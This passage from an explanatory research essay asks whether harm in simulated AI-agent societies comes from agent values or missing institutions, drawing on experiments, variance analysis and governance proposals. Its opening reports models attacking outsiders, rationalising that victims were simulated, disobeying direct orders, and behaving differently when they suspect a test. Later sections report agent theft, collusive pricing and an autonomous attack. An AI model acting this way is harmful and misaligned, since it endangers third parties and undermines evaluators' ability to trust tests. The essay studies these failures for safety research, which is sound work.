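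If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have made attacks less frequent. A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also told the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Its behavior seems to have depended more on whether it had been explicitly told not to attack than on whether somebody would get hurt, although three attacks against a direct order are still alarming.

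The model also gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of being an AI agent. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to complete the task. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning" in its own investigation, along with "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

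Other models behaved similarly to varying degrees. Six of the seven models compared in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged that attacking would cause real harm. In a separate set of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% for Claude Opus 5.

The low rates are also hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models attacked less but were more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better values. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes a similar gap in Anthropic's own tests. The company found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up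 from 32% for Opus 5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. This is sensible for safety tests, since a model might wrongly act on the same suspicion in the real world, as Mythos 5 did. It is less persuasive for a town openly presented as fiction, where an agent may correctly conclude that its victim doesn't exist. In that case, varying how the town is described to the agents is more informative than assuming either that the crimes reveal the agents' values or that they mean nothing.

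### What private reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can sometimes read this reasoning, which can suggest explanations that the actions alone wouldn't. In the cybersecurity scenarios, Opus 5 and several other models decided against an attack mainly because it was harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Both decisions would count as good behaviour in a log of actions, but Mythos 5 might stop holding back once an attack became easier.

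The same question applies to an AI town without theft. Its agents may have objected to stealing, or they may never have found a neighbour with enough credits to be worth robbing. A researcher can test this by making theft easier and seeing whether it increases.

The written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, because it comes from the same model whose conduct is in question. Järviniemi and colleagues list this as a limitation. In their replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit thought about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may not have noticed the harm, may not have cared about it or may not have written the thought down.

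An agent's stated reasons are more useful when an experiment can test them. If an agent writes that it stole because it was about to starve, the researcher can rerun the same day with enough food for the agent. If it still steals, starvation was probably not the real reason.

### What would justify blaming values

Values become the best explanation for harm when it passes several different tests. Each rules out another explanation.

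| The harm is | How to check | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | The agent predicts the damage correctly, and a forecast doesn't stop it | Poor planning |
| Avoidable | The agent had a harmless way to survive and continue | An impossible world |
| Unrewarded | It continues when it brings no gain | Incentives in the rules |
| Uninvited | It continues with neutral roles and when the agent believes the victims are real | Harmful instructions or role-play |
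| Repeated across worlds | It appears under different rules, stories and resources | A peculiarity of one world |

Most of the 2024 GovSim collapses fail the first test because many agents didn't understand how their catches affected the resource. The murders in CIVA fail two other tests because the rules rewarded murder and, in the communities that collapsed without benevolence, the prompts encouraged indifference to other residents.

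Selfishness is also a value, so requiring that harm be unrewarded may excuse agents that steal only for money. A single profitable theft is still weak evidence about an agent's values, because almost any agent will cause some harm if the reward is large enough. The smallest gain for which an agent will cause a given amount of harm is more informative. If a model robs its neighbours for a tiny profit in a fishery, a market and a town, after passing the other tests, it is reasonable to blame its values even though it would stop if theft didn't pay.

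Mythos 5 comes closer to meeting the standard than the agents in these simulated societies do. It could recognise the harm when asked, it could have stopped, and nobody had invited it to attack outsiders. Similar behaviour appeared in many scenarios, though all involved cybersecurity. But the attacks were a way to complete its task, so they are better evidence that it gave too little weight to other people than that it wanted to hurt them.

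## Vary agents and institutions together

Changing only the agents, or only the institutions, can show that a change was enough to prevent a collapse, but not whether it would work in other circumstances. A court that saves a town of selfish agents might do nothing for a town of careless ones. To find out, a researcher can run every population under every institution, which statisticians call a crossed or factorial design. Four models and five sets of rules make twenty combinations.

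### What single changes miss

Suppose a researcher can add a court to a town, replace its agents with gentler ones, or do both. The table shows how many times out of 100 runs each of three imaginary towns would survive.

| Town | Neither change | Gentler agents only | Court only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The changes add up | 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
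| Only both together work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

A researcher who tried the changes one at a time would miss the results in the last column. In the top row, teams that tested different changes would blame different causes, each with good evidence. In the bottom row, both teams would report that their change didn't help, even though the two changes together save 80 runs.

The interaction effect is the part of an outcome that depends on the pairing of agent and institution and belongs to neither alone:

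*Interaction* = both − agents only − court only + neither

It is −80 in the top row, 0 in the middle one and +80 in the bottom one.

Borah's shared-pool game is a real example of the top row. Every pool that GPT-5 agents shared with a king collapsed, but either removing the king or switching to GPT-4o was enough to prevent collapse in all five runs. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the king or the model was the real cause.

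In Rehm's harshest lake, the treasury and extended reasoning each raised the number of intact runs from 1 to 11 out of 40. Rehm tested them separately, so the results don't show what they would do together. If their effects simply added up, 21 runs would stay intact. The number might stay near 11 if both changes rescue the same communities, or approach 40 if better reasoning helps agents use the treasury.

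### Four models in five markets

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a crossed design on a small market. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could each supply one at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 120, reached when the three buyers with the highest values traded with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Each model played ten separate markets of five periods under each of five trading rules, with the same values, costs and payoff instructions throughout.

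In the call market, all traders submit sealed prices and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers accept one or pass. The posted-bid market reverses these roles. In the continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers with sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask.

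The table shows the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
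| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini did best in the call market and in bilateral bargaining but worst by far in the double auction. Sonnet came second in the double auction and last under every other rule. Researchers who tested only one of these markets could have ranked Gemini best or worst, depending on which market they chose.

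The same agents also split the gains differently depending on which side posted the prices. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted them, but 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted prices tended to make attractive offers that gave most of the gain to the other side. Someone who saw only one of these markets might conclude that the models favoured buyers, or that they favoured sellers, depending on which one they saw.

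Part of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from the rule itself, because random pairing sometimes matches a buyer who would pay 50 with a seller whose cost is 85. Honest traders, who always offer their true values and costs, would gain 101.25 on average, since the gains from all 16 possible pairs add up to 405 and each buyer meets each seller a quarter of the time. That is 84% of the maximum, compared with 100% in the call market. The models averaged 56%, so most of their loss came from how they bargained. Gemini's 81% is close to the honest traders' result.

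The software prevented buyers from bidding above their values and sellers from asking below their costs, the same constraint that makes zero-intelligence traders efficient. So no trade could lose money, and no trader could starve. Chupilkin also tested only one set of values and costs. The experiment shows that agents and rules can interact strongly, but not how often such interactions decide whether a society collapses.

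### Split the variation into three parts

An analysis of variance splits the differences among the 20 results into a part associated with the trading rule, a part associated with the model, and a remainder specific to each pairing of the two. Chupilkin doesn't report this split, so the figures here are new calculations from the published averages.

The 20 results average 69.84. The call market's average is 18.7 points higher, and bilateral bargaining's is 13.4 points lower. Squaring the five rules' differences from the overall average, adding the squares and multiplying by four, because each rule covers four models, gives 2,234. The models' averages are 72.7, 81.0, 56.9 and 68.8, and the same calculation for them, multiplying by five instead of four, gives 1,510. The total, 6,905, is the sum of the squared differences between each of the 20 results and 69.84. The pairings of rules and models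 account for the rest of that total.

| Part | Sum of squares | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Trading rule | 2,234 | 32% |
| Model | 1,510 | 22% |
| Pairing, including chance | 3,161 | 46% |
| Total | 6,905 | 100% |

Gemini's result in the double auction shows where the 46% comes from. Double auctions are 1.7 points better than the average of 69.8 and Gemini is 1.0 point worse, so adding the two effects predicts 70.5. The actual result is 35.2, about 35 points lower. In bilateral bargaining, Gemini does about 26 points better than the same method predicts. These two results account for 60% of the pairings' sum of squares.

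Some of the remainder is luck, because ten new markets would produce slightly different averages. But luck alone would produce a remainder this large only if each average were typically off by about 16 points, which would require individual markets to swing between almost no gain and the maximum. Researchers who have every market's results can measure the luck from how much the ten markets in each pairing differ.

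### Why a share of the variation isn't a share of the cause

We can't conclude from this that institutions are 32% responsible for how well these markets work. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, which criticises attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick makes no sense, because the wall needs both.

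Lewontin points out that if we analyse differences instead of the wall itself, the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be in the sample. The trading results show how strong this dependence can be. Without Gemini, the shares become 59% for the rule, 33% for the model and 8% for the pairing, although the other three models behave exactly as before. With only Sonnet and Gemini, and only double auctions and bilateral bargaining, the pairing's share is 99.9%. The rule and the model then seem to account for almost nothing, although changing either can move the result by more than 45 points.

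Emergence World is an extreme case because its five towns all started with the same rules. Those rules can't explain any of the variation between the towns, even if a court could have prevented every crime.

The shares also don't predict what would happen if everyone used the same institution. The variance of the 20 results is 345, and the trading rule accounts for 32% of it. If everyone used posted offers, the variance between models would fall to 53, but if everyone used the double auction, it would rise to 451 because Gemini does poorly in that market.

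Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction", which records how each genotype turns out in each environment. The full table of trading results does the same for models and rules, and it is much more useful than the three percentages. Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects add up, as in the middle row of the imaginary towns. Each change then has the same effect whatever it is paired with, and the analysis can estimate that effect.

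Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends a causal reading of variance shares, arguing that even a share specific to one population can be evidence that genes cause some of the differences there, as long as genes and environments don't interact strongly or tend to occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, though a few defend causal readings. In Chupilkin's experiment, every model faced every rule, so particular models didn't tend to occur with particular rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both the rules and the models made a difference. But the two interacted so much that the shares can't predict how much a particular repair would help.

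### Divide the credit with Shapley values

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced another way to divide credit. The method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in the outcome when it is added.

Suppose a designer starts with Sonnet traders in bilateral bargaining, at 33.2%, and ends with Gemini traders in a double auction, at 35.2%. Changing the model first raises the result by 47.8 points, and changing the rule then lowers it by 45.8. Changing the rule first raises it by 48.2 points, and changing the model then lowers it by 46.2. The Shapley values are:

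*Model*: (47.8 − 46.2) ÷ 2 = 0.8

*Rule*: (48.2 − 45.8) ÷ 2 = 1.2

These add up to the total gain of 2 points, as Shapley values always do. But they are a poor guide for the designer, because either change alone would have more than doubled the traders' gains. In the three imaginary towns, the court and the gentler agents each receive a Shapley value of 40, even though one town needs only one of the changes and another needs both. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore also publish the results for every combination.

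*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for an extreme event among individual actions. The researchers take a simulated economy, stock market or social network that ended in such an event, replace some of the actions with ones that experts consider safe, and run the simulation again. Four agents acting over five steps take 20 actions, which have more than a million possible subsets, so the method estimates the values from a sample. The values can also show when the risk built up. In the economy with GPT-4o mini agents, most of the risk had typically accumulated less than a third of the way to the crisis, while in the stock market it appeared just before the crash.

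However, this method assigns shares of the risk only to actions. Those shares add up to the whole risk, so none of it can be attributed to a missing court or reserve. The method can help identify which agents mattered under the existing rules, but to compare agents with institutions, a researcher has to include the institution among the contributors.

Shapley values also depend on which agents are in the sample. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applied a related method to discussions among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, such as a small simulation might use, users from that group received 48%. According to the paper, a large share doesn't prove that removing those users would have changed the outcome.

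### Compare a stronger model with a better institution

A developer whose simulated society is failing usually has to choose between specific repairs, and a crossed design can compare them directly. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) makes this comparison with groups that solve puzzles. In one puzzle, 16 cards each give a clue about which of 12 answers is correct, and no worker sees enough cards to solve it alone. The institution checks each worker's record against the card and combines the valid records in one table.

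Groups running on a small Llama model with this institution beat a Llama model almost nine times its size without it by 58 percentage points, using the same number of model calls. The small model was right 26% of the time when the workers' cards covered 36% of the decisive clues, 96% of the time when they covered 76%, and every time when they covered all of them. The larger model could reason better, but that couldn't make up for never receiving the clues together.

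Han also tests broken institutions, which keep the procedure but remove what should make it work, like a sham court. In a test of keeping shared records up to date, the working version beat the broken one by 15, 15 and 30 percentage points for three models, and only the 30-point difference was clearly more than chance. Han's groups faced puzzles rather than famine, so the results are more useful for designing such a test than for predicting whether courts or better models would save a town.

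### How many runs, and of what?

Interactions are harder to detect than ordinary effects because they combine the uncertainty of four results. Suppose each of four combinations is run ten times and about half of all runs survive. The 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points for the court's average effect and about 62 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 20 points would take about 96 runs of each combination, or 384 in total. A small crossed study can therefore detect a very large interaction, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

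Ten agents in one town don't count as ten independent runs. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of one model different private briefs on a budget decision and a personality test before and after 30 rounds of conversation. Their answers changed by about 0.9 points more, in total across five traits, than those of copies with the same briefs but no conversation. About three quarters of this extra change also appeared when the copies wrote privately without partners, and chance could explain the rest. The evidence that other agents caused the change is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

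Zheng and colleagues are still right to treat each population as one observation, because when a lake is empty, it is empty for everyone.

Counting runs rather than agents also shows when an experiment is too small. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run with a court does better than every run without one, a difference that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. With four runs in each group, the probability falls to about 3%. Counting the eight agents in each run as separate observations would make the smaller experiment look far more convincing than it is.

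Using the same random seeds in every combination can reduce the number of runs needed. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program uses, so two towns with the same seed can face the same bad winters. Suppose random weather typically changes the final stock by 20 tons, and randomness in the agents' decisions changes it by 10. Giving both towns the same weather cancels the larger effect, so the researcher needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. The weather should have its own sequence of random numbers, because if theft uses the same one, a single extra theft will change every later winter.

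Researchers should also choose the measure of collapse before they see the results. Rehm's treasury and extended reasoning tie on intact runs, but the treasury does better on how many members remained. The scale can also determine whether there appears to be an interaction. If a court cuts thefts from 100 to 50 in one population and from 20 to 10 in another, it prevents 40 more thefts in the first, which looks like an interaction. But there is no interaction on a percentage scale, because the court halves theft in both.

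An analysis planned in advance can still fail to answer the right question. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) covers 2,304 episodes in which an AI planner assigns work on behalf of two parties. It combines six institutional treatments with four levels of pressure and four families of models. The main formula, fixed in advance, lets an institution's effect vary with the pressure but adds only a constant for each model, so it can't detect a rule that restrains one model and not another. That kind of pairing mattered most in Chupilkin's markets.

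### Trace one collapse by running it again

Developers may also want to know why one particular society collapsed. They usually read the log, or have an AI model read it, and pick out the step that caused the collapse. Careful readers often disagree about which step that was. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 289 logs of AI teams and marked the steps that caused failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. AI judges also disagreed with one another, and a single model gave different answers when asked repeatedly.

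Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, got better agreement by asking annotators to name one responsible component and one decisive step. Agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best AI method that only read the full logs matched the annotators' final choice of step 30% of the time. The rate was 17% when the logs left out what the agents had been told and how the system was set up, and 33% when the method had the full logs and could also rerun the system.

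Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive step depends partly on the institution. If one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking it, the researchers blame the checker for missing the error. In a system without a checker, inventing the fact could be the decisive mistake.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026) define the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting a single action would have reversed the failure. But their AI judge estimates this step from the log, without correcting the action and rerunning the system. They argue that reruns can be unstable because changing one step also changes the later prompts and actions. This instability is a good reason to rerun each change many times, and it also makes a prediction from the log alone less trustworthy.

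Some collapses have no single decisive step. Suppose a village has 20 sacks of grain and needs 15 to survive the winter, but two thieves take 6 each. Returning either thief's grain would leave 14 sacks, still too few, so neither theft is decisive on its own, although the village would have survived if neither had happened. A lock on the granary would also have saved it, but we wouldn't discover that by looking only for a fatal action.

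In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) want researchers to back up claims about why an agent failed by running the alternative. The researcher saves the system partway through a run, changes only the part of the agent's history that supposedly caused the failure, and lets the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to measure whether the saved version reproduces the original.

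One test shows why restored runs should be compared with the original. Researchers saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from the copies with a fixed program instead of a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. None of these differences changed the final result in this test, but a simulated town where one punch can start a feud may be more sensitive to them.

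The same method could test whether the first punch in Grok's town mattered. A researcher would save the town just before Blackbox hits Anchor, including every agent's memory, credits and energy. Commercial models may not repeat their answers exactly even from an identical state, so each version needs many continuations. The results might look like this:

| Change at the saved moment | Collapses in 20 continuations |
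|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Blackbox walks away | 15 |
| A working court opens | 6 |
| Both | 5 |

With these invented numbers, the punch started the feud in the original log but made little difference to the town's survival, because another quarrel would usually have started one anyway. Adding a court made a large difference whether or not Blackbox threw the punch. If the unchanged town had collapsed in only 3 of its 20 continuations, the original collapse would have been mostly bad luck from that point on, and neither the punch nor the missing court would explain much of it.

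## Decide who answers for a missing institution

If reruns like these show that a working court would have saved Grok's town, both the designers and the agents may be responsible for its absence. The designers left the court out, but the agents could have proposed one at their town hall. Claude's agents used an identical town hall to pass laws on their first day. If Grok's agents had wanted their town to survive and known how to plan, they might have built the court themselves.

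If good, capable agents always build the institutions they need, then a missing institution is more evidence of a fault in the agents, and values and institutions aren't rival explanations. In 2021, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano debated a much larger version of the question, which was whether AI systems that faithfully serve their owners could still cause a disaster that none of the owners wanted.

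### A disaster without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant and one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, explains that a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, accounts for these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

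In Critch's main story, software learns to do managers' jobs. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it, and the automated ones trade more and more with one another. Regulators can't follow what is happening, but goods are cheap and few people object. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third, some banks automate instead of falling behind. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates faster.

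Critch thinks there are two useful ways to intervene: making sure that all the agents strongly prefer human survival, and reducing the competitive pressure. He considers both "arguably necessary".

His stories illustrate such a process, but they can't show how common it is, since he chose every ending. Simulations are better evidence, because researchers can swap the agents. The energy reserve is a fairly good candidate, because agents on all three models drained it when it refilled too slowly. Borah's game with a king is a poor one, because the outcome depended on the model.

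### Why wouldn't the agents speak up?

Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its owner wants. In the discussion under Critch's post, he argued that the systems in the story are not intent aligned. An automated chief executive that keeps its board happy while leading everyone towards extinction isn't doing what the board wants. An aligned one would explain the danger, ask for help in avoiding it and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories.

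Christiano also doubted that competition would force aligned companies to abandon people. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, and one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the generous owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of each owner's wealth is proportional to the share reinvested, the generous owner's wealth grows roughly 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)), and their share falls by only about 31%. But the calculation assumes that nobody takes the generous owner's property.

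Critch replied that boards might knowingly give up control. Regular meetings with the automated executive slow a company down, so the board tells it to stop asking for them, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept these meetings, but none wants to be the only one holding them.

They disagreed partly about words. Christiano called an executive that drifts like this plainly misaligned, while Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and worried about small shortfalls adding up. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. If each of a million decisions had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, at least one disaster would be practically certain. However, this assumes that nobody catches an error before it does lasting damage. Courts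 and feedback loops are meant to catch errors, so the arithmetic is mainly an argument for building such institutions.

### What the agents would need

Agents that mean well can build a missing institution only if they see the problem, have the resources to negotiate, finish in time and have the power to hold one another to what they agree.

Agents with good intentions can still lack foresight, so an investigator can't infer bad values from a missing institution. GPT-5-mini's agents rarely broke the rules but died without ever holding a vote, perhaps because they wanted to keep the town alive and didn't know how. Their failure doesn't refute Christiano, who was writing about far more capable systems than these budget models.

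*Bargaining costs* matter less to agents that care about one another. Suppose a court would be worth 3 credits to each of ten agents, but one of them would have to do 8 credits' worth of work to set it up. The town would gain 22 credits overall, but the founder would lose 5, so a selfish agent wouldn't do the work. An agent that valued its neighbours' credits *w* times as much as its own would do it if 3 + 27*w* were more than 8, which requires only a modest *w* of more than about 0.19.

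But suppose each agent perfectly serves a different owner, and each owner cares only about their own credits. Then *w* is zero for all ten agents, and they get a court only if they can agree to share the cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

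The *time* agents take to reach an agreement can greatly increase how much they must give up. On Rehm's harshest lake, four agents that catch 29 fish a round instead of the sustainable 28 can no longer feed themselves by the fifth round. If they agree to refill the lake after one round of overfishing, they have to give up only 2 fish in total. After two rounds they must give up 6, after three 14 and after four 32. Agents that need four rounds to negotiate may starve under a law that would have required almost no sacrifice in the first. Real markets can move even faster. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

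Well-meaning agents often lack *the power to bind others*. Rehm's agents drafted and then voted down laws that might have saved them. A pact that works only when everybody joins is less likely to succeed the more parties it needs. If each party independently joins with a probability of 95%, five parties succeed 77% of the time and fifty succeed only 8% of the time. Another commenter under Critch's post argued that a handful of governments could force their companies to slow down, which is easier to imagine than a voluntary pact among all the companies.

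An investigator can remove these obstacles one at a time and rerun the town:

| Possible obstacle | Change to the town |
|---|---|
| Foresight | Show the agents a forecast of deaths with and without a court |
| Bargaining costs | Put a finished proposal for a court on the agenda |
| Time | Stop hunger and attacks while the agents debate |
| Power to bind | Let a simple majority create a court whose fines are automatic |

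If the agents create a court only after one of these changes, the obstacle it removed helps explain why they had none. If they still refuse to create one after all four obstacles are removed, that is some evidence that the cause is their values, or prompts that told them to prefer conflict.

People rarely have to pass such a test, because they inherit most of their institutions. Hadfield and Koh note that even simple trade relies on property and contract law. Merchants created some institutions themselves, such as records of who had cheated, but they also relied on states to establish people's identities. The Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames in the 4th century BCE to make taxation easier, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. A modern shopkeeper who has never founded a land registry is not dishonest for that reason. Hadfield (2026)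 argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI governance also needs bodies and procedures to produce and apply rules, and that most debates overlook this need and focus on the rules themselves.

### When agents cooperate too well

The ability to strike bargains isn't always good for everyone else. Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

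| Failure | What happens | Example in a simulated town | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Everyone wants to save the burning library, but each waits for the others | A duty roster |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Each fisher takes more to get ahead of the rest | Enforceable quotas |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | Food sellers agree to keep prices high | Monitoring of sellers' deals |

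The same institution can correct one failure and cause another. A private channel would help agents organise against a fire, but it would also help sellers fix prices. Hadfield and Koh report that independent AI pricing agents have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated games. So agents skilled enough to build a court might build a cartel instead, even while each serves its owner faithfully.

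The classification leaves out some collapses that matter here. An agent that starves while holding 15 credits hasn't failed to cooperate with anyone, and no bargain could feed everyone in a town that has too little food. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some risks come from agents' general incompetence rather than their objectives.

### A court with the same faults as the accused

A town that votes to create a court still needs judges. If the judges run on the same model as the thieves, they may share the faults that made the court necessary.

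In the earlier example, a court that got one verdict in five wrong could no longer deter a theft worth 6 credits with a fine of 10. Suppose the town appoints three such judges and follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the court is wrong only 10.4% of the time. An honest agent can then expect to pay 7.9 credits less in fines than a thief, which is more than the theft is worth. But if the judges are copies that always make the same mistakes, the court is still wrong 20% of the time and still can't deter the theft.

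The copies would also look more trustworthy than three independent judges, because they would be unanimous every time, even though they would be wrong in a fifth of cases. Independent judges would be unanimous in 52% of cases, and only 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Gradient Institute warns that shared failures like the copies' can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement. Real copies would probably fall between these two cases, because one model can give different answers to the same question.

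There is little direct evidence about whole governments of AI agents. One forum user posted two informal simulations. The first had twelve agents, including a policymaker, an arbitrator and a security officer, and the second had a central bank, a tax authority and several regulators. All the agents had cooperative or public-spirited goals. The logs soon included accounts of tampering with audit records and an attempt to steal passwords. In the second simulation, the tax authority's findings contradicted a whistleblower's records, and the police left an investigation so they could control a protest. The user concluded that agents with the power to govern become corrupt without any prompting.

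The published extracts don't support that conclusion. They mostly show agents detecting wrongdoing, not committing it. The software, Concordia, can use a language model to narrate events, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. That narrator may have invented the criminals so that the investigators had cases to work on. The user also reported no comparison with other models or with fewer institutions. At most, the logs suggest that agencies could obstruct one another even when each is doing its job.

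A better test would try the same thieves under three kinds of judge: an agent running on the thieves' own model, an agent running on a different model, and a short program that checks accusations against the action log. If only the program deters theft, the town needed a court that its own members couldn't have run.

Companies that build agents could have a similar conflict of interest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that these companies shouldn't own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs their agents.

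### From a simulated town to a real network

Unlike the agents in Grok's town, a real company's agents usually have a human owner whom courts can hold responsible, and someone can normally switch them off. But real networks lack some things the town had.

| Stabilizer | In Emergence World | In real deployments | What real networks may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Lasting names, and witnesses who know the thief | Owners' accounts and business registration | A reliable link from each agent to its owner |
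| Law | Complaints, but no judge | Courts and liability law | Clear liability for acts the owner didn't foresee |
| Human owner | None inside the town | Usually a person or company | An owner who can watch and control the agent |
| Shutdown | Removal by a 70% vote | Owners and providers can stop an agent | A way to find and stop every copy |
| Payments | No refund after a theft | Banks that check identities and can freeze accounts | Similar controls on cryptocurrencies |

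*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides the necessary infrastructure into three functions: linking actions to those responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. Emergence World was good at linking actions to those responsible but had almost no means of remedying harm. Real networks have courts, but the courts may not know whom to summon. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, states this problem as "Which AI did it?"

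Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) discuss an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but if an attacker covered their tracks, the victim might have nobody to sue. Agents can also split into versions, copy themselves or merge, so even a name may not identify the same agent for long.

Hadfield and colleagues describe a registry that works rather like licence plates. An owner registers an agent with a third party, which issues an identifier that doesn't reveal the owner's name. Anyone who deals with the agent can check that the identifier exists, and can ask for more information before a risky transaction. If the agent causes harm, a legal process can reveal the owner. Existing law might then be enough, without making the agent a legal person.

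Finding an agent's owner doesn't settle who is liable. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that a principal usually answers only for acts within an agent's authority. It is hard to say what falls outside the authority of an agent told to go and make a million dollars.

Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and that business customers check the registration, perhaps each time they use a model. With those checks in place, suspending a model's registration could also quickly halt its use. When she wrote, the United States had no registration system specifically for AI.

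Existing rules can also be the wrong ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes a patchwork of rules, including older anti-bot rules that can block agents people have authorised to act for them. It proposes that agents disclose whom they serve and why, and that websites justify any restrictions by citing the harm they expect.

A finding that Grok's town collapsed for lack of a court is therefore fairly reassuring about an agent with a known owner whom a court can reach, but much less so about an agent nobody can trace. A finding that the agents' values caused the collapse may apply more widely, because an agent keeps the same model wherever it runs. But an ordinary customer's prompt doesn't tell an agent to manufacture conflict, so that finding applies outside the town only if the investigator has already ruled out the town's prompts as the cause.

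### The same failure with two repairs

Suppose a company wants ten purchasing agents, all running the same model, to share a budget for cloud computing. In its sandbox, they order too much, cancel one another's reservations and exhaust the budget in 16 of 20 runs. A planner could have made the money last, and the agents correctly predict that it will run out. The company tries adding a quota that rejects excessive orders and blocks hostile cancellations, then switching to another model instead, then doing both. The table shows two possible sets of results, with invented numbers.

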